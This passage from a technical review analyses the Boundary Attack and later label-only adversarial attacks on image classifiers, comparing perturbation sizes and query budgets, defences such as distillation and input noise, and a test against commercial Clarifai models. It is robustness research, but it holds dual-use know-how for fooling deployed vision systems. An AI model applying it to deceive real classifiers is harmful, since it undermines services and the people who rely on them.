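| Boundary Attack | 6.5e-3 | 3.3e-5 | 9.9e-6 |
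| Ratio | 1.35 | 1.10 | 1.74 |

The largest gap in either table is on VGG-19, where the Boundary Attack's perturbations were 32% longer. Switching from an untargeted to a targeted attack on that network made the Boundary Attack's typical perturbation 5.8 times as long, but Carlini-Wagner's only 3.2 times as long. This fits Vo and colleagues' finding that the starting image matters a great deal in targeted attacks, though one ImageNet network is weak evidence for a general claim.

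Both tables compare medians, so they don't show on what share of the images the Boundary Attack found the smaller perturbation.

### What the scores mean in grey levels

To tell how large a perturbation a score represents, we need to know the pixel scale. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) divides every value by the width of the allowed range before computing the mean squared distance, so pixels run from 0 to 1. The formula given by Brendel and colleagues omits this step, but their numbers only make sense on that scale. Their MNIST score of 3.6e-3 then corresponds to a distance of 1.68, roughly comparable to the average of 1.13 that Xiao and colleagues measured for the Boundary Attack on another MNIST network. If pixels ran from 0 to 255, the same score would mean a distance of 0.007 on the 0 to 1 scale, far below what any attack has found.

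The square root of the score, multiplied by 255, is therefore the root-mean-square change per input value, in grey levels:

| | Boundary Attack, untargeted | Best gradient-based, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | Carlini-Wagner, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.3 | 12.0 | 20.6 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| VGG-19 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.08 | 0.07 | – | – |
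| Inception-v3 | 0.07 | 0.06 | – | – |

A change of 15 levels is visible on a black and white digit, but a change of 0.08 levels is too small for anyone to see. An ordinary image file can't store a change that small because it holds pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255.

If the photograph has whole-number values, rounding the adversarial image to the nearest whole numbers removes every change smaller than half a level. With a root-mean-square change of 0.08 levels, at most 2.6% of the values can have changed by half a level or more. If the changes are spread out like random noise, none of the 150,528 values will have. The rounded image is then identical to the original photograph, and the classifier labels it correctly.

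The attacker can avoid this by rounding at random. A value of 100.06 becomes 101 with a probability of 6% and 100 otherwise, so the rounded image contains the intended perturbation on average. The rounding errors point in random directions and hardly move the image relative to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, they shift it by about a third of a level, compared with a perturbation about 31 levels long. An attacker who first moves the image a few per cent further from the original would nearly always keep the wrong label.

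However, random rounding makes the perturbation larger. It changes about 6% of the values by a whole level, which raises the score about tenfold, to roughly 1e-6, but the perturbation is still invisible.

The ImageNet scores therefore measure how close the decision boundary lies to a photograph when the network accepts fractional pixel values. An attacker who has to upload ordinary image files can't achieve these scores, so the gap between DeepFool's 0.07 levels and the Boundary Attack's 0.08 makes no practical difference to them. The gap does matter to a researcher measuring a network's robustness, because the researcher can feed in any pixel values.

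### How strong were the rivals?

Brendel and colleagues call the attack competitive with the best gradient-based attacks. In a later summary, they say its median perturbation was always within a factor of two of the best attack's, and the tables support this even for squared distances. But the claim depends on how strong the other attacks were.

They ran Carlini-Wagner with its default settings, and the results suggest that these settings held it back. DeepFool beat it on four of the five networks, and on ResNet-50 Carlini-Wagner's score was almost three times DeepFool's (lower is better). This is strange because *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* describes DeepFool as much weaker than Carlini-Wagner. The same paper found that Carlini-Wagner's performance fell by almost 50% when its learning rate was wrong by a factor of ten, and that larger errors made it fail completely.

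To be fair to its rivals, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* tried up to 96 settings for Carlini-Wagner on each network, with five repetitions. It compared the result with DDN, a newer L2 attack that needs less tuning, and with its own attack, which follows the boundary as the Boundary Attack does but uses gradients. The median L2 distances over 1,000 images were:

| Network | Carlini-Wagner, tuned | DDN | Boundary-following attack with gradients |
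|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |

On the undefended ResNet-50, the new attack's perturbations were only about 7% shorter than those of a well-tuned Carlini-Wagner attack. Progress on undefended networks since 2017 has therefore been modest, and the large improvements came on defended ones. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) presents another gradient-based attack and claims results similar to or better than those of the best earlier attacks. Although its name resembles that of the Boundary Attack, it needs full access to the network.

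The scores from 2017 correspond to distances on ResNet-50 of 0.12 for the Boundary Attack, 0.11 for DeepFool and 0.18 for Carlini-Wagner. The strongest attack of 2019 reached 0.13, but the two papers probably used different images or different versions of the network, because DeepFool also appears to beat that attack, which is unlikely on equal terms. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* did not run the Boundary Attack, so it doesn't show whether the Boundary Attack matched the 2019 attack.

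Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) ran about ten L2 attacks on the same ordinary network in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. The Boundary Attack's median distance was 1.2, compared with 1.1 when they took the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. When they counted only perturbations shorter than 1.5, the network still classified 21% of the images correctly under the Boundary Attack, 13% under the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats a gradient step many times, and 8% under all the attacks combined. The Boundary Attack thus did well on the typical image, but for a sizeable minority of images it missed small perturbations that other attacks found.

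### Defensive distillation

Brendel and colleagues expected their attack to be most useful where gradients mislead, and they tested this on a defence known to hide them. Defensive distillation relies on the softmax function, which turns a network's scores z into probabilities. A temperature T controls how sharp these probabilities are:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A high temperature T spreads the probability over many classes, while a low one gives nearly all of it to the top class. The defender trains a network at a high temperature, trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and then uses the second network at T = 1.

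This last change makes the gradient vanish. Suppose that T was 100 during training, and that the top class outscores the runner-up by 500. In training this counts as a gap of 5, and the runner-up gets a probability of about 0.7%. At T = 1 the gap counts in full, and the runner-up's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. Most gradient-based attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, −log p_c, where c is the correct class. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score z_i at T = 1 is

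$$p_i - 1 \;\text{ for } i = c, \qquad p_i \;\text{ for } i \neq c.$$

When p_c is 1 and every other probability is 0, all of these derivatives are zero, so attacks such as FGSM have no direction to follow. The success rate of gradient-based attacks on distilled networks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%.

Dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change which one is highest, so the temperature has no effect on the label. The decision boundary therefore stays where it is. Carlini and Wagner had already shown this in 2016 by running the same attacks on the scores instead of the probabilities, which brought the success rate back to almost 100%. Brendel and colleagues gave the Boundary Attack only the label:

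| | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.2e-2 | fails | 2.5e-5 | fails |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6e-3 | 4.2e-3 | 5.6e-6 | 1.3e-5 |

The paper describes the perturbations for the ordinary and distilled networks as fairly similar in size. That is true of MNIST, where the distance grew by 8%, but on CIFAR-10 the score more than doubled and the distance grew by 52%. The CIFAR-10 perturbation is still tiny, at 0.92 grey levels instead of 0.60, so distillation doesn't make the network robust. The experiment doesn't establish why the score rose. Distillation may have moved the boundary slightly further from the images, the walk may have got stuck more often, or two separately trained networks may differ by that much anyway. Testing several networks of each kind, or running the Carlini-Wagner attack on the networks' output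 scores, would have helped to separate these explanations.

### Defences that looked stronger than they were

Distillation was a solved case. The Boundary Attack was more informative on a defence that experts still trusted. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained an MNIST network on adversarial examples in which each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Schott and colleagues, who include two of the Boundary Attack's inventors among their senior authors, describe it as the only defence that researchers then considered effective. They tested whether it also resisted perturbations measured in L2 distance, and compared it with other MNIST networks. The table gives median distances, and an attack that finds a smaller one is stronger:

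| | Ordinary network | Madry's network | Network with black-and-white input |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 1.1 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| DeepFool | 1.2 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepFool with estimated gradients | 1.3 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Best attack on each image | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Gradient-based attacks made Madry's network look four to eight times as robust as the ordinary one. The Boundary Attack found median L2 distances of 1.4 for Madry's network and 1.2 for the ordinary one, so the real gain was small. Madry and colleagues had reported a median above 5 for their network. Schott and colleagues point out that, without the Boundary Attack, the network would have looked more robust than it is.

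*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) traces the problem to the network's first layer, which gives a gradient-based attacker no information about which pixels to change. The paper also found that models trained with Madry's method appeared more robust to gradient-based L2 attacks than models trained directly on L2 perturbations, and it attributes this apparent advantage to masked gradients.

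The boundary-following attack with gradients reached a perturbation size of 1.15 on this network, so the Boundary Attack's 1.4 was not the true minimum. The Carlini-Wagner attack stayed at 3.24 even after tuning. Starting on the adversarial side and staying near the boundary seems to help both because labels are informative there and because gradients are more reliable.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also used the attack to test MNIST networks trained to resist three types of perturbation at once. Networks trained on the worst of the three, or on all three together, resisted gradient-based attacks reasonably well, but they could be vulnerable to the Boundary Attack and the Pointwise Attack. The Pointwise Attack, which Schott and colleagues introduced, also uses only labels. It adds black and white specks until the label changes, then resets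 pixels one at a time while the label stays wrong.

### Where the walk itself falls short

The last column of the table shows the opposite failure. The network in that column turns each pixel black if its value is below 0.5 and white if it is above, then classifies the image. DeepFool with estimated gradients found adversarial images at a median distance of 0.9, while the Boundary Attack stopped at 3.3.

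A plane is a very poor model of this boundary. Changing a pixel has no effect until its value crosses 0.5, and then it has its full effect at once. MNIST pixels are nearly always black or white, so moving one across the threshold requires a distance of about 0.5. A distance of 0.9 corresponds to about three such pixels, and 3.3 to about 44. The Boundary Attack seems to have ended with many more changed pixels than it needed.

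A likely reason is that the walk gets stuck in corners. Suppose the label is wrong only while ten particular pixels stay past the threshold, and the source steps have brought all ten right up to it. A random sideways move pushes each pixel back with probability one half, so only about one move in 1,000 keeps all ten past the threshold. At a flat boundary, about one move in two would keep the label wrong. Shrinking the step doesn't help, because the corner has the same shape at every scale.

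Schott and colleagues saw the same weakness in one of their own models. It learns what each digit looks like, picks the digit that best explains the image, and also converts the pixels to black and white. The Boundary Attack's median distance on this model was 6.0, while the best combination of attacks reached 1.3. On the version without the conversion, the Boundary Attack came much closer to the best result, with 2.6 against 2.3. Schott and colleagues conclude that no single attack works best on all models. A year earlier, Rauber and colleagues had already recommended running as many attacks as possible and taking the smallest perturbation that any of them finds.

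### What happens when the classifier answers at random?

A defender can make the classifier's answers random, for example by adding a little noise to every image it receives. Brendel and colleagues argued that decision-based attacks could be much more robust to this than attacks that use gradients or scores, but they offered no experiment. One feature of the algorithm is a reason to doubt this: the attacker keeps a proposal as soon as the classifier mislabels it, and never queries that image again. If the label was wrong only because of the noise, the walk continues from an image that isn't adversarial.

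The flat-boundary calculation shows how this plays out. Suppose that the defender adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label, and this part also has standard deviation σ, whatever the number of inputs. An image that lies a distance m inside the adversarial region therefore gets an adversarial label with probability

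$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where m is negative on the original image's side. An image that lies σ beyond the boundary on the wrong side still gets an adversarial label 16% of the time, and one that lies 2σ beyond it gets one 2.3% of the time.

For a CIFAR-10 image at distance 1 from the original, a sideways Boundary Attack step with δ = 0.01 typically changes the image's distance from the boundary by only about 0.0002. Noise with σ = 0.01, which is about two and a half grey levels, changes it by about 55 times as much. Near the boundary, the predicted label then depends almost entirely on the noise rather than on the proposed step.

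The errors also accumulate. Every proposal lies closer to the original image, so each false answer the attacker accepts moves the image toward the region that the classifier labels correctly. Once the image is well inside that region, most proposals fail. The step-size rule then shrinks the steps as if they were too large, which can't fix the problem. The attack can end with a tiny ε and look converged, although the classifier usually labels the final image correctly.

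Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, measured the effect. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network on 1,000 correctly classified images and counted an attack as successful if it found a perturbation no longer than 1.0. The success rates of the Boundary Attack were:

| Noise added to each input value | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 69.5% | 84.6% |
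| σ = 0.001 (a quarter of a grey level) | 33.0% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| σ = 0.01 (two and a half grey levels) | 14.0% | 17.8% | 20.0% |

With σ = 0.01, the defence reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary images only from 91.3% to 90.6%. Byun and colleagues also measured how often the noise changed the network's label. At the same σ, this happened about 2% of the time for ordinary images but about 25% of the time for images queried by the four label-only attacks, because these attacks work so close to the boundary.

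On ImageNet, Byun and colleagues tested three score-based attacks and three label-only ones, not including the Boundary Attack, with 20,000 queries each. With σ = 0.01, the success rates of the label-only attacks fell from 72–99.6% to 7–8.4%. The score-based attacks did slightly better, falling from 74–98% to 10–16%, so these results don't support the idea that labels withstand randomness better than scores do. On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack coped better with the weaker noise than two later label-only attacks did. The success rate of GeoDA, by Rahmati and colleagues, fell from 76.5% to 12.2%, and that of Sign-OPT fell from 91.2% to 23.4%.

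### Can the attacker average the noise away?

An attacker can try to counter random noise by sending each image several times and taking the majority label. Byun and colleagues tried this with ten queries per proposal. Against noise with σ = 0.01, the Boundary Attack succeeded 32.9% of the time after 100,000 queries, compared with 20.0% after 10,000 queries without repetition.

The flat-boundary calculation gives a reason for this small return. A majority vote over R queries near the boundary is about as precise as a single query with noise of

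$$\sigma_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{1.25\,\sigma}{\sqrt{R}}.$$

Ten queries per proposal therefore reduce the effective noise only from σ = 0.01 to about 0.004. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 160 queries per proposal. The attacker would need about 1.6 million queries for a small CIFAR-10 image to match the 61.3% that the attack reached under the weaker noise.

Byun and colleagues add that averaging fails in principle, because a network's average output under noise differs from its output without noise. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the attacker wants to fool the defended system, including its noise. The relevant boundary is therefore where the majority label changes.

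Other countermeasures would need fewer queries than voting on every proposal. The attacker could query the current image again from time to time and step back if it is no longer adversarial, or keep the step sizes from shrinking below the scale of the noise. Byun and colleagues didn't test either for the Boundary Attack. Limiting the step sizes this way would also limit how close the walk could come to the minimum, because the best step size shrinks with the boundary angle.

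*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) analyses the same trade-off for attacks that use scores. The defence works better when its noise is larger relative to the attacker's probes. An attacker can respond with larger probes, but these make the gradient estimate less accurate. Repeating queries helped some attacks considerably. Square Attack, a random search that uses scores, failed on 30% of CIFAR-10 images with one query per candidate and on 12% with ten, within the same budget of 10,000 queries. Two attacks that estimate gradients did slightly worse on ImageNet when they repeated queries, because the budget then allowed fewer steps. If the defender first trains the network further on noisy images, the defence can use stronger noise without losing much accuracy.

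### Noise stops the attack without making the network robust

The Boundary Attack also failed against randomized classifiers in several other tests. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) found it ineffective against MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that use noise. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, found it unsuccessful against a network with noise in front of every convolutional layer, which they attributed to the attack walking along a random decision boundary. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, added noise to a network's hidden layers at inference. They report better resistance to score-based and decision-based attacks, with little loss of accuracy and no extra training.

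A failed Boundary Attack on a network that alters its input as a defence is weak evidence about whether small adversarial perturbations exist. Dziedzic and Krishnan gave attackers full access to networks defended with noise, compression or coarser colours. The attackers defeated these defences by making the perturbation somewhat larger, and they didn't need to know which defence was in use. Images made to survive one type of noise reduced the accuracy of all six defences by more than 40 percentage points. Robustness improved only when the defender also trained the network with the noise.

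Small input noise thus hinders label-only attackers as distillation hindered gradient-based ones, by making the boundary harder to find while barely moving it. Byun and colleagues don't expect their defence to stop transfer-based attacks. An ImageNet attack that combined queries with gradients from substitute networks still succeeded on 61% of images with σ = 0.01, down from 100% without the noise.

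The noise is still useful to a company whose attackers can only query its model. Adding it takes one line of code and lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, and it multiplies the number of queries an attacker needs. But a researcher who measures robustness by running the Boundary Attack on a randomized classifier will get a misleading result unless the attack accounts for the randomness.

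### The Clarifai test

One of the two commercial Clarifai models recognised more than 500 brands, and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. Brendel and colleagues picked several photographs with a clearly visible logo or face, cropped them to a square and shrank them to 100 by 100 pixels, which gives 30,000 input values. They checked that Clarifai identified each one correctly before they ran the attack.

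The attack succeeded against the Clarifai models, but they were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. For a few images, such as the Shell and SAP logos, the squared distance per value was around 1e-7, as for ResNet-50. For most images it was between 1e-3 and 1e-2. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, that is a root-mean-square change of 8 to 25 grey levels, or about 60 to 190 times the typical change for VGG-19. Brendel and colleagues say that some of the images had slightly noticeable noise but that most were close to indistinguishable from the originals. This is plausible for a busy photograph at the lower end of the range, but a change of 25 levels spread evenly over a small image would be hard to miss.

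The few very small perturbations are also puzzling. If the images were sent to Clarifai as ordinary files with whole-number values, a score of 1e-7 would mean that only about 200 of the 30,000 values had changed, each by a single level. That is possible if the original logo was almost exactly on the boundary. Otherwise, Clarifai must have accepted fractional values. Brendel and colleagues don't say how they sent the images.

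The paper also doesn't explain why most of the perturbations were so much larger. The attacks may have used few queries, since each one goes over the internet, but the paper doesn't give the number. In the flat-boundary calculation, 10,000 proposals bring an image with 30,000 inputs within about 4.3 times the minimum distance, so a budget of that size wouldn't explain a factor of 60. The models may have been more robust, or the service may have erased small changes when it processed the images, for example by resizing or compressing them.

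The test shows that the attack can work on a deployed system whose design and training data the attacker doesn't know, which was an open question for photographs in 2017. It doesn't show how often the attack works, because Brendel and colleagues chose the images themselves, show five for each model, and don't report how many attempts they made or how many failed.

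## What did later attacks keep, and what did they replace?

Like the Boundary Attack, most later label-only attacks start with an image that the classifier already gets wrong and move it closer to the original. But they choose the next image differently, and few accept the first random move that works.

### Using the failed moves: HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump, the attack of Chen and colleagues, uses the rejected proposals that the Boundary Attack discards. Each round starts with a binary search between the current image and the original, which brings the image to the boundary. The attacker then tests a batch of tiny random changes to that image, estimates from the labels which way the boundary faces, and jumps in that direction.

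Let p₁ to p_B be random directions of length 1, let h be the length of the probes, and let λ(y) be +1 if the image y is adversarial and −1 if it isn't. The estimate of the boundary's perpendicular is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \lambda(x + h\,p_b)\; p_b.$$

A probe that crosses the boundary thus counts in favour of the opposite direction.

On a curved boundary, long probes give a skewed estimate. Chen and colleagues bound this bias under the assumption that the gradient of the margin S changes at a limited rate L near x. The cosine of the angle between the average estimate and the true perpendicular is then at least

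$$1 - \frac{9 L^2 h^2 n^2}{8\,\lVert \nabla S(x) \rVert_2^2}.$$

The bias disappears as h goes to zero. Because of the factor n², the probes must shrink in proportion to 1/n, so the attack sets h to the distance from the original divided by n. For a photograph at distance 10, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a probe changes each value by about 0.00004 grey levels.

The theorem describes the average estimate, so it doesn't account for the noise in any single estimate. HopSkipJump uses 100 probes in the first round and 100√t in round t. For a photograph, if the boundary is flat, the cosine between the perpendicular and an estimate from 100 probes is 0.021, so the first jump points almost 89 degrees away from the perpendicular.

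Binary search also never lands exactly on the boundary. If the image lies slightly inside, most probes return +1, and summing their directions mostly adds noise. Chen and colleagues subtract the average label of the batch before weighting the directions, and they prove that this lowers the variance when the labels are uneven enough. The search has to be precise because the probes are short, and for a photograph it takes about 26 queries per round.

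### Why a poor direction is good enough

The flat-boundary calculation shows how an estimate 89 degrees off can still help. Suppose that the attacker jumps a distance a·d along an estimate whose cosine with the perpendicular is c, then returns to the boundary along the line towards the original. The distance changes by the factor

$$\frac{d_{\text{new}}}{d} = \frac{\sqrt{1 + 2ac\cos\alpha + a^2}}{1 + ac/\cos\alpha}.$$

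The numerator reflects the distance added by jumping in mostly useless directions, and the denominator reflects the reduction from moving further inside the adversarial region. The denominator is large when the line to the original runs nearly parallel to the boundary. In the first round, HopSkipJump tries a jump as long as the whole distance (a = 1). With c = 0.021, this jump more than halves the distance if the attacker starts at 100 times the minimum distance, but lengthens it by 17% from ten times the minimum. In later rounds, the attacker starts with a jump of d/√t and halves its length if the jump leaves the adversarial region.

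With the best jump length, HopSkipJump reduces the logarithm of the distance by about sin²α tan²α/(πn) per probe, compared with 0.083 tan²α/n per proposal for an ideally tuned Boundary Attack. Far from the original image, HopSkipJump is almost four times as fast by this measure, not counting its binary searches. The advantage disappears at about 1.16 times the minimum distance, because the perpendicular to the boundary then lies mostly along the line to the original, and knowing that component doesn't help.

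Chen and colleagues prove convergence only for an attacker who knows the exact gradient. They assume two classes, a smooth margin S, and a gradient that never vanishes on the boundary. If the jump in round t has length d·t^(−q), with q strictly between 1/2 and 1, the boundary angle satisfies

$$1 - \cos\alpha_t \le C\,t^{\,q-1}$$

for some constant C, so the image approaches a stationary point. The attack itself uses q = 1/2, just outside the range that the theorem covers, and it uses estimates from labels.

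### HopSkipJump against the Boundary Attack

Chen and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 images for each small-image dataset and on 100 for ImageNet. The median L2 distances, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, include these:

| | Boundary Attack, 1,000 queries | HopSkipJump, 1,000 | Boundary Attack, 5,000 | HopSkipJump, 5,000 | Boundary Attack, 20,000 | HopSkipJump, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
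| MNIST, untargeted | 6.14 | 2.46 | 5.45 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet), untargeted | 2.78 | 0.56 | 2.34 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet), targeted | 7.83 | 2.53 | 5.91 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50), untargeted | 36.86 | 9.75 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 2.71 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50), targeted | 87.49 | 71.99 | 82.91 | 38.79 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump finds shorter perturbations than the Boundary Attack in every row, but on MNIST the two are nearly equal by 20,000 queries. On ImageNet, where the images have 192 times as many inputs, the Boundary Attack's untargeted perturbation is still more than three times as long as HopSkipJump's.

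The Boundary Attack's untargeted ImageNet distance hardly changes between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, then falls twelvefold by 20,000. On a flat boundary, a well-tuned walk would halve its distance between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, so geometry alone doesn't explain the stall. The likely cause is the step sizes. Chen and colleagues ran the published code with its suggested settings and started near the boundary, where a source step of 1% almost always fails until the attacker has reduced it many times. The 5,000-query results therefore mostly reflect how slowly the Boundary Attack adjusts its step sizes. The 20,000-query columns are a fairer comparison of the two ways of choosing a direction.

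HopSkipJump also saves time, because the probes in a round don't depend on each other and the attacker can send them as one batch. In the Boundary Attack, each proposal depends on whether the last one succeeded.

Chen and colleagues also adapted the attack to the L-infinity distance, the largest change to any single value. The attacker moves every value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the estimate, then returns to the boundary by clipping every value to within a shrinking limit of the original. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, the median largest change was 0.007, or about 1.8 grey levels, compared with 7.7 grey levels for the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack isn't designed to keep this change small, so the comparison mainly shows that it is poorly suited to L-infinity.

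On three defended MNIST networks, the Boundary Attack did about as well as HopSkipJump in L2 distance when both had enough queries, but it had no success within 1,000 queries. One of the defences classifies an image by a majority vote over random points around it. The vote blurs the boundary and made HopSkipJump's binary search unstable, so Chen and colleagues stopped each search earlier. With that change, HopSkipJump fooled the network on 93% of images within an L2 distance of 3.0, using 2,000 queries.

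### Computing the direction instead of guessing it

An attacker who holds the network doesn't need probes at all. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel and his co-authors kept the start on the wrong side and the walk along the boundary, but replaced the random proposal with the solution of an optimisation problem. With b for the gradient of the margin S at x, the step η solves

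$$\min_{\eta} \lVert x + \eta - o \rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le x_i + \eta_i \le 1, \quad b \cdot \eta = -S(x), \quad \lVert \eta \rVert_2 \le R.$$

These conditions closely resemble those Brendel and colleagues set for a random proposal in 2017. The pixel limits are the same, and the radius R serves the same purpose as δ. The condition on b places the new image on the estimated boundary, so the attacker no longer has to propose a step and check whether it fails.

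The radius R is the attack's only setting, and making it 100 times too large or too small worsened the results by less than 15%. The attack works with L0, L1 and L-infinity distances as well as L2. When no value in the image could change by more than 0.0006, the undefended ResNet-50 still classified 37.0% of images correctly under this attack, compared with 50.2% under the better of two versions of projected gradient descent, the standard L-infinity attack.

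The attacker needs a gradient at every step, so the criterion must be differentiable. This rules out criteria such as word error rate, which the Boundary Attack could use unchanged.

### Better guesses

Brunner and colleagues kept the random walk and changed which sideways moves the attacker is likely to draw. They used Perlin noise, a smooth pattern from computer graphics, to change neighbouring pixels together. A mask multiplies the move at each pixel by the current difference from the original, so that pixels that already match stay nearly unchanged. The attacker can also tilt the moves towards the gradient of a substitute network. In a targeted test on ImageNet with 15,000 queries, the success rate rose from 33% to 57% with smooth noise alone, to 44% with the mask alone and to 38% with the substitute alone. Smooth noise and the mask together reached 80% without a second network, and adding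 the substitute raised this to 85%.

The flat-boundary calculation explains why a narrower choice of directions helps. Suppose the attacker draws sideways moves from only n′ dimensions, which contain a share ρ of the squared length of v, the most useful sideways direction. The walk then behaves as if the image had n′/ρ inputs instead of n. Dropping 90% of the dimensions therefore speeds it up as long as the rest contain more than a tenth of v's squared length. But the attacker can't correct errors outside the chosen dimensions, so ρ falls and the advantage shrinks as the walk goes on.

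Other attacks learn the useful directions as they run. Xu and colleagues describe two examples. The Evolutionary Attack adapts the covariance of its random moves, and AHA uses the history of its queries to guide the search.

### Searching over directions from the original image

Ray-search attacks give up the walk. The attacker minimises the distance to the boundary over all directions θ from the original image:

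$$f(\theta) = \min\left\{ \tau > 0 : o + \tau\,\frac{\theta}{\lVert \theta \rVert_2} \text{ is adversarial} \right\}.$$

The OPT attack, from *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018), estimates a gradient from the differences between f for θ and f for slightly altered directions. Each measurement of f requires a binary search, so a single gradient estimate takes many queries.

Sign-OPT replaces most of these searches with single queries. The attacker changes the direction slightly, keeps the distance at f(θ), and checks the label. If the image is adversarial, the boundary in the new direction is no further away. Geometrically, this is the same query as the Boundary Attack's orthogonal step, a small sideways move at constant distance from the original. But in Sign-OPT, the attacker collects about 200 results, including non-adversarial ones, before moving.

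Sideways probes also avoid HopSkipJump's weakness near the minimum, because they have no component along the line to the original. On a flat boundary, they lower the logarithm of the distance by about tan²α/(πn) per probe, however close the image is to the minimum. That is almost four times the Boundary Attack's rate and about 1.6 times the limit for any walk that accepts or rejects random sideways moves one by one.

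Xu and colleagues add momentum to this scheme. Their attack, ARS-OPT, estimates the gradient slightly ahead of the current point, in the direction the search has been moving. For an idealised version, they prove that the excess distance shrinks like 1/T² after T iterations, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that f is smooth and convex, which can't hold for a boundary with several separate local minima.

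For L-infinity distance, the search can be simpler still. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RayS, a 2020 attack that raises or lowers every input value by the same amount, starting with all of them raised. It flips the direction of large blocks of values, then smaller and smaller ones, and keeps a flip only if it brings the boundary closer. Like the Boundary Attack, RayS is a greedy search, but it changes blocks of signs instead of adding random noise. ADBA, a later version, compares two candidates at the same distance instead of measuring each one's distance to the boundary by binary search.

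### Is it worth returning to the boundary?

HopSkipJump and most of its successors return the image to the boundary in every round. The attack in *Triangle Attack* does without this. Its attacker picks a random plane through the original and the current image, and builds a triangle with these two images as corners and the next image as the third. If β is the angle at the original and ω the angle at the new image, the law of sines gives

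$$\frac{d_{\text{new}}}{d} = \frac{\sin(\beta + \omega)}{\sin\omega}.$$

The attack starts with ω at 90 degrees, where the ratio is cos β, so the smallest angle it tries, 11.25 degrees, shortens the distance by 1.9%. If the new image isn't adversarial, it tries the mirror image with −β, and abandons the plane if that also fails. If either succeeds, it runs a short binary search for a larger β. The attack raises ω after a success and lowers it slightly after a failure, much as the Boundary Attack adapts its steps.

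This works only with a narrower choice of directions. On a ResNet-18 with 1,000 queries, the attack brought 51.5% of images to a root-mean-square change of at most 0.01 (about 2.5 grey levels) when it searched the lowest 10% of image frequencies, compared with 3% when it searched the pixels directly. Adding a binary search in every iteration lowered the success rate.

The boundary still matters despite this result. Even with 10,000 queries, the attack succeeded on at most 60% of images at the same threshold, while the best gradient-estimating rival reached 92% after 9,000. A combined attack that switched to estimating gradients after 2,000 queries reached 95% with 7,000. Geometric moves that use few queries work well while the image is far from the original, but getting closer seems to need the more careful estimates that only labels at the boundary can give.

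### Who wins with few queries?

Brunner and colleagues ran the most direct test of the original walk with few queries. They attacked an Inception-v3 network with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, chose a random target class for each, and started from the closest image of that class. An attack succeeded if it reached an L2 distance of 25.89. A change of that size is about 13 grey levels per colour value and may well be visible.

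| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 3% | 17% | 33% |
| OPT (ray search) | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| Transfer attack from a substitute network | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Biased Boundary Attack (Brunner and colleagues) | 10% | 48% | 85% |

The plain Boundary Attack clearly beat ray search here, and did better than earlier papers had reported, as Brunner and colleagues note. Brunner and colleagues had replaced its step sizes and chosen a good starting image, but they ran OPT with its recommended settings.

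Chen and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack with its published settings. On ImageNet, OPT had the lower untargeted median distance at 5,000 queries (13.91 against 31.95), but the Boundary Attack had the lower one at 20,000 (2.71 against 5.26). The ranking of the two attacks therefore depends on the query budget and on who chose the step sizes, and neither test shows which idea is better.

All these budgets are also far below the 1.2 million queries that Brendel and colleagues used on ResNet-50, and even 20,000 is less than 2% of that. The tests show that the walk starts slowly, but they don't measure how small its perturbations eventually become.

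### Where the attack stands in 2026

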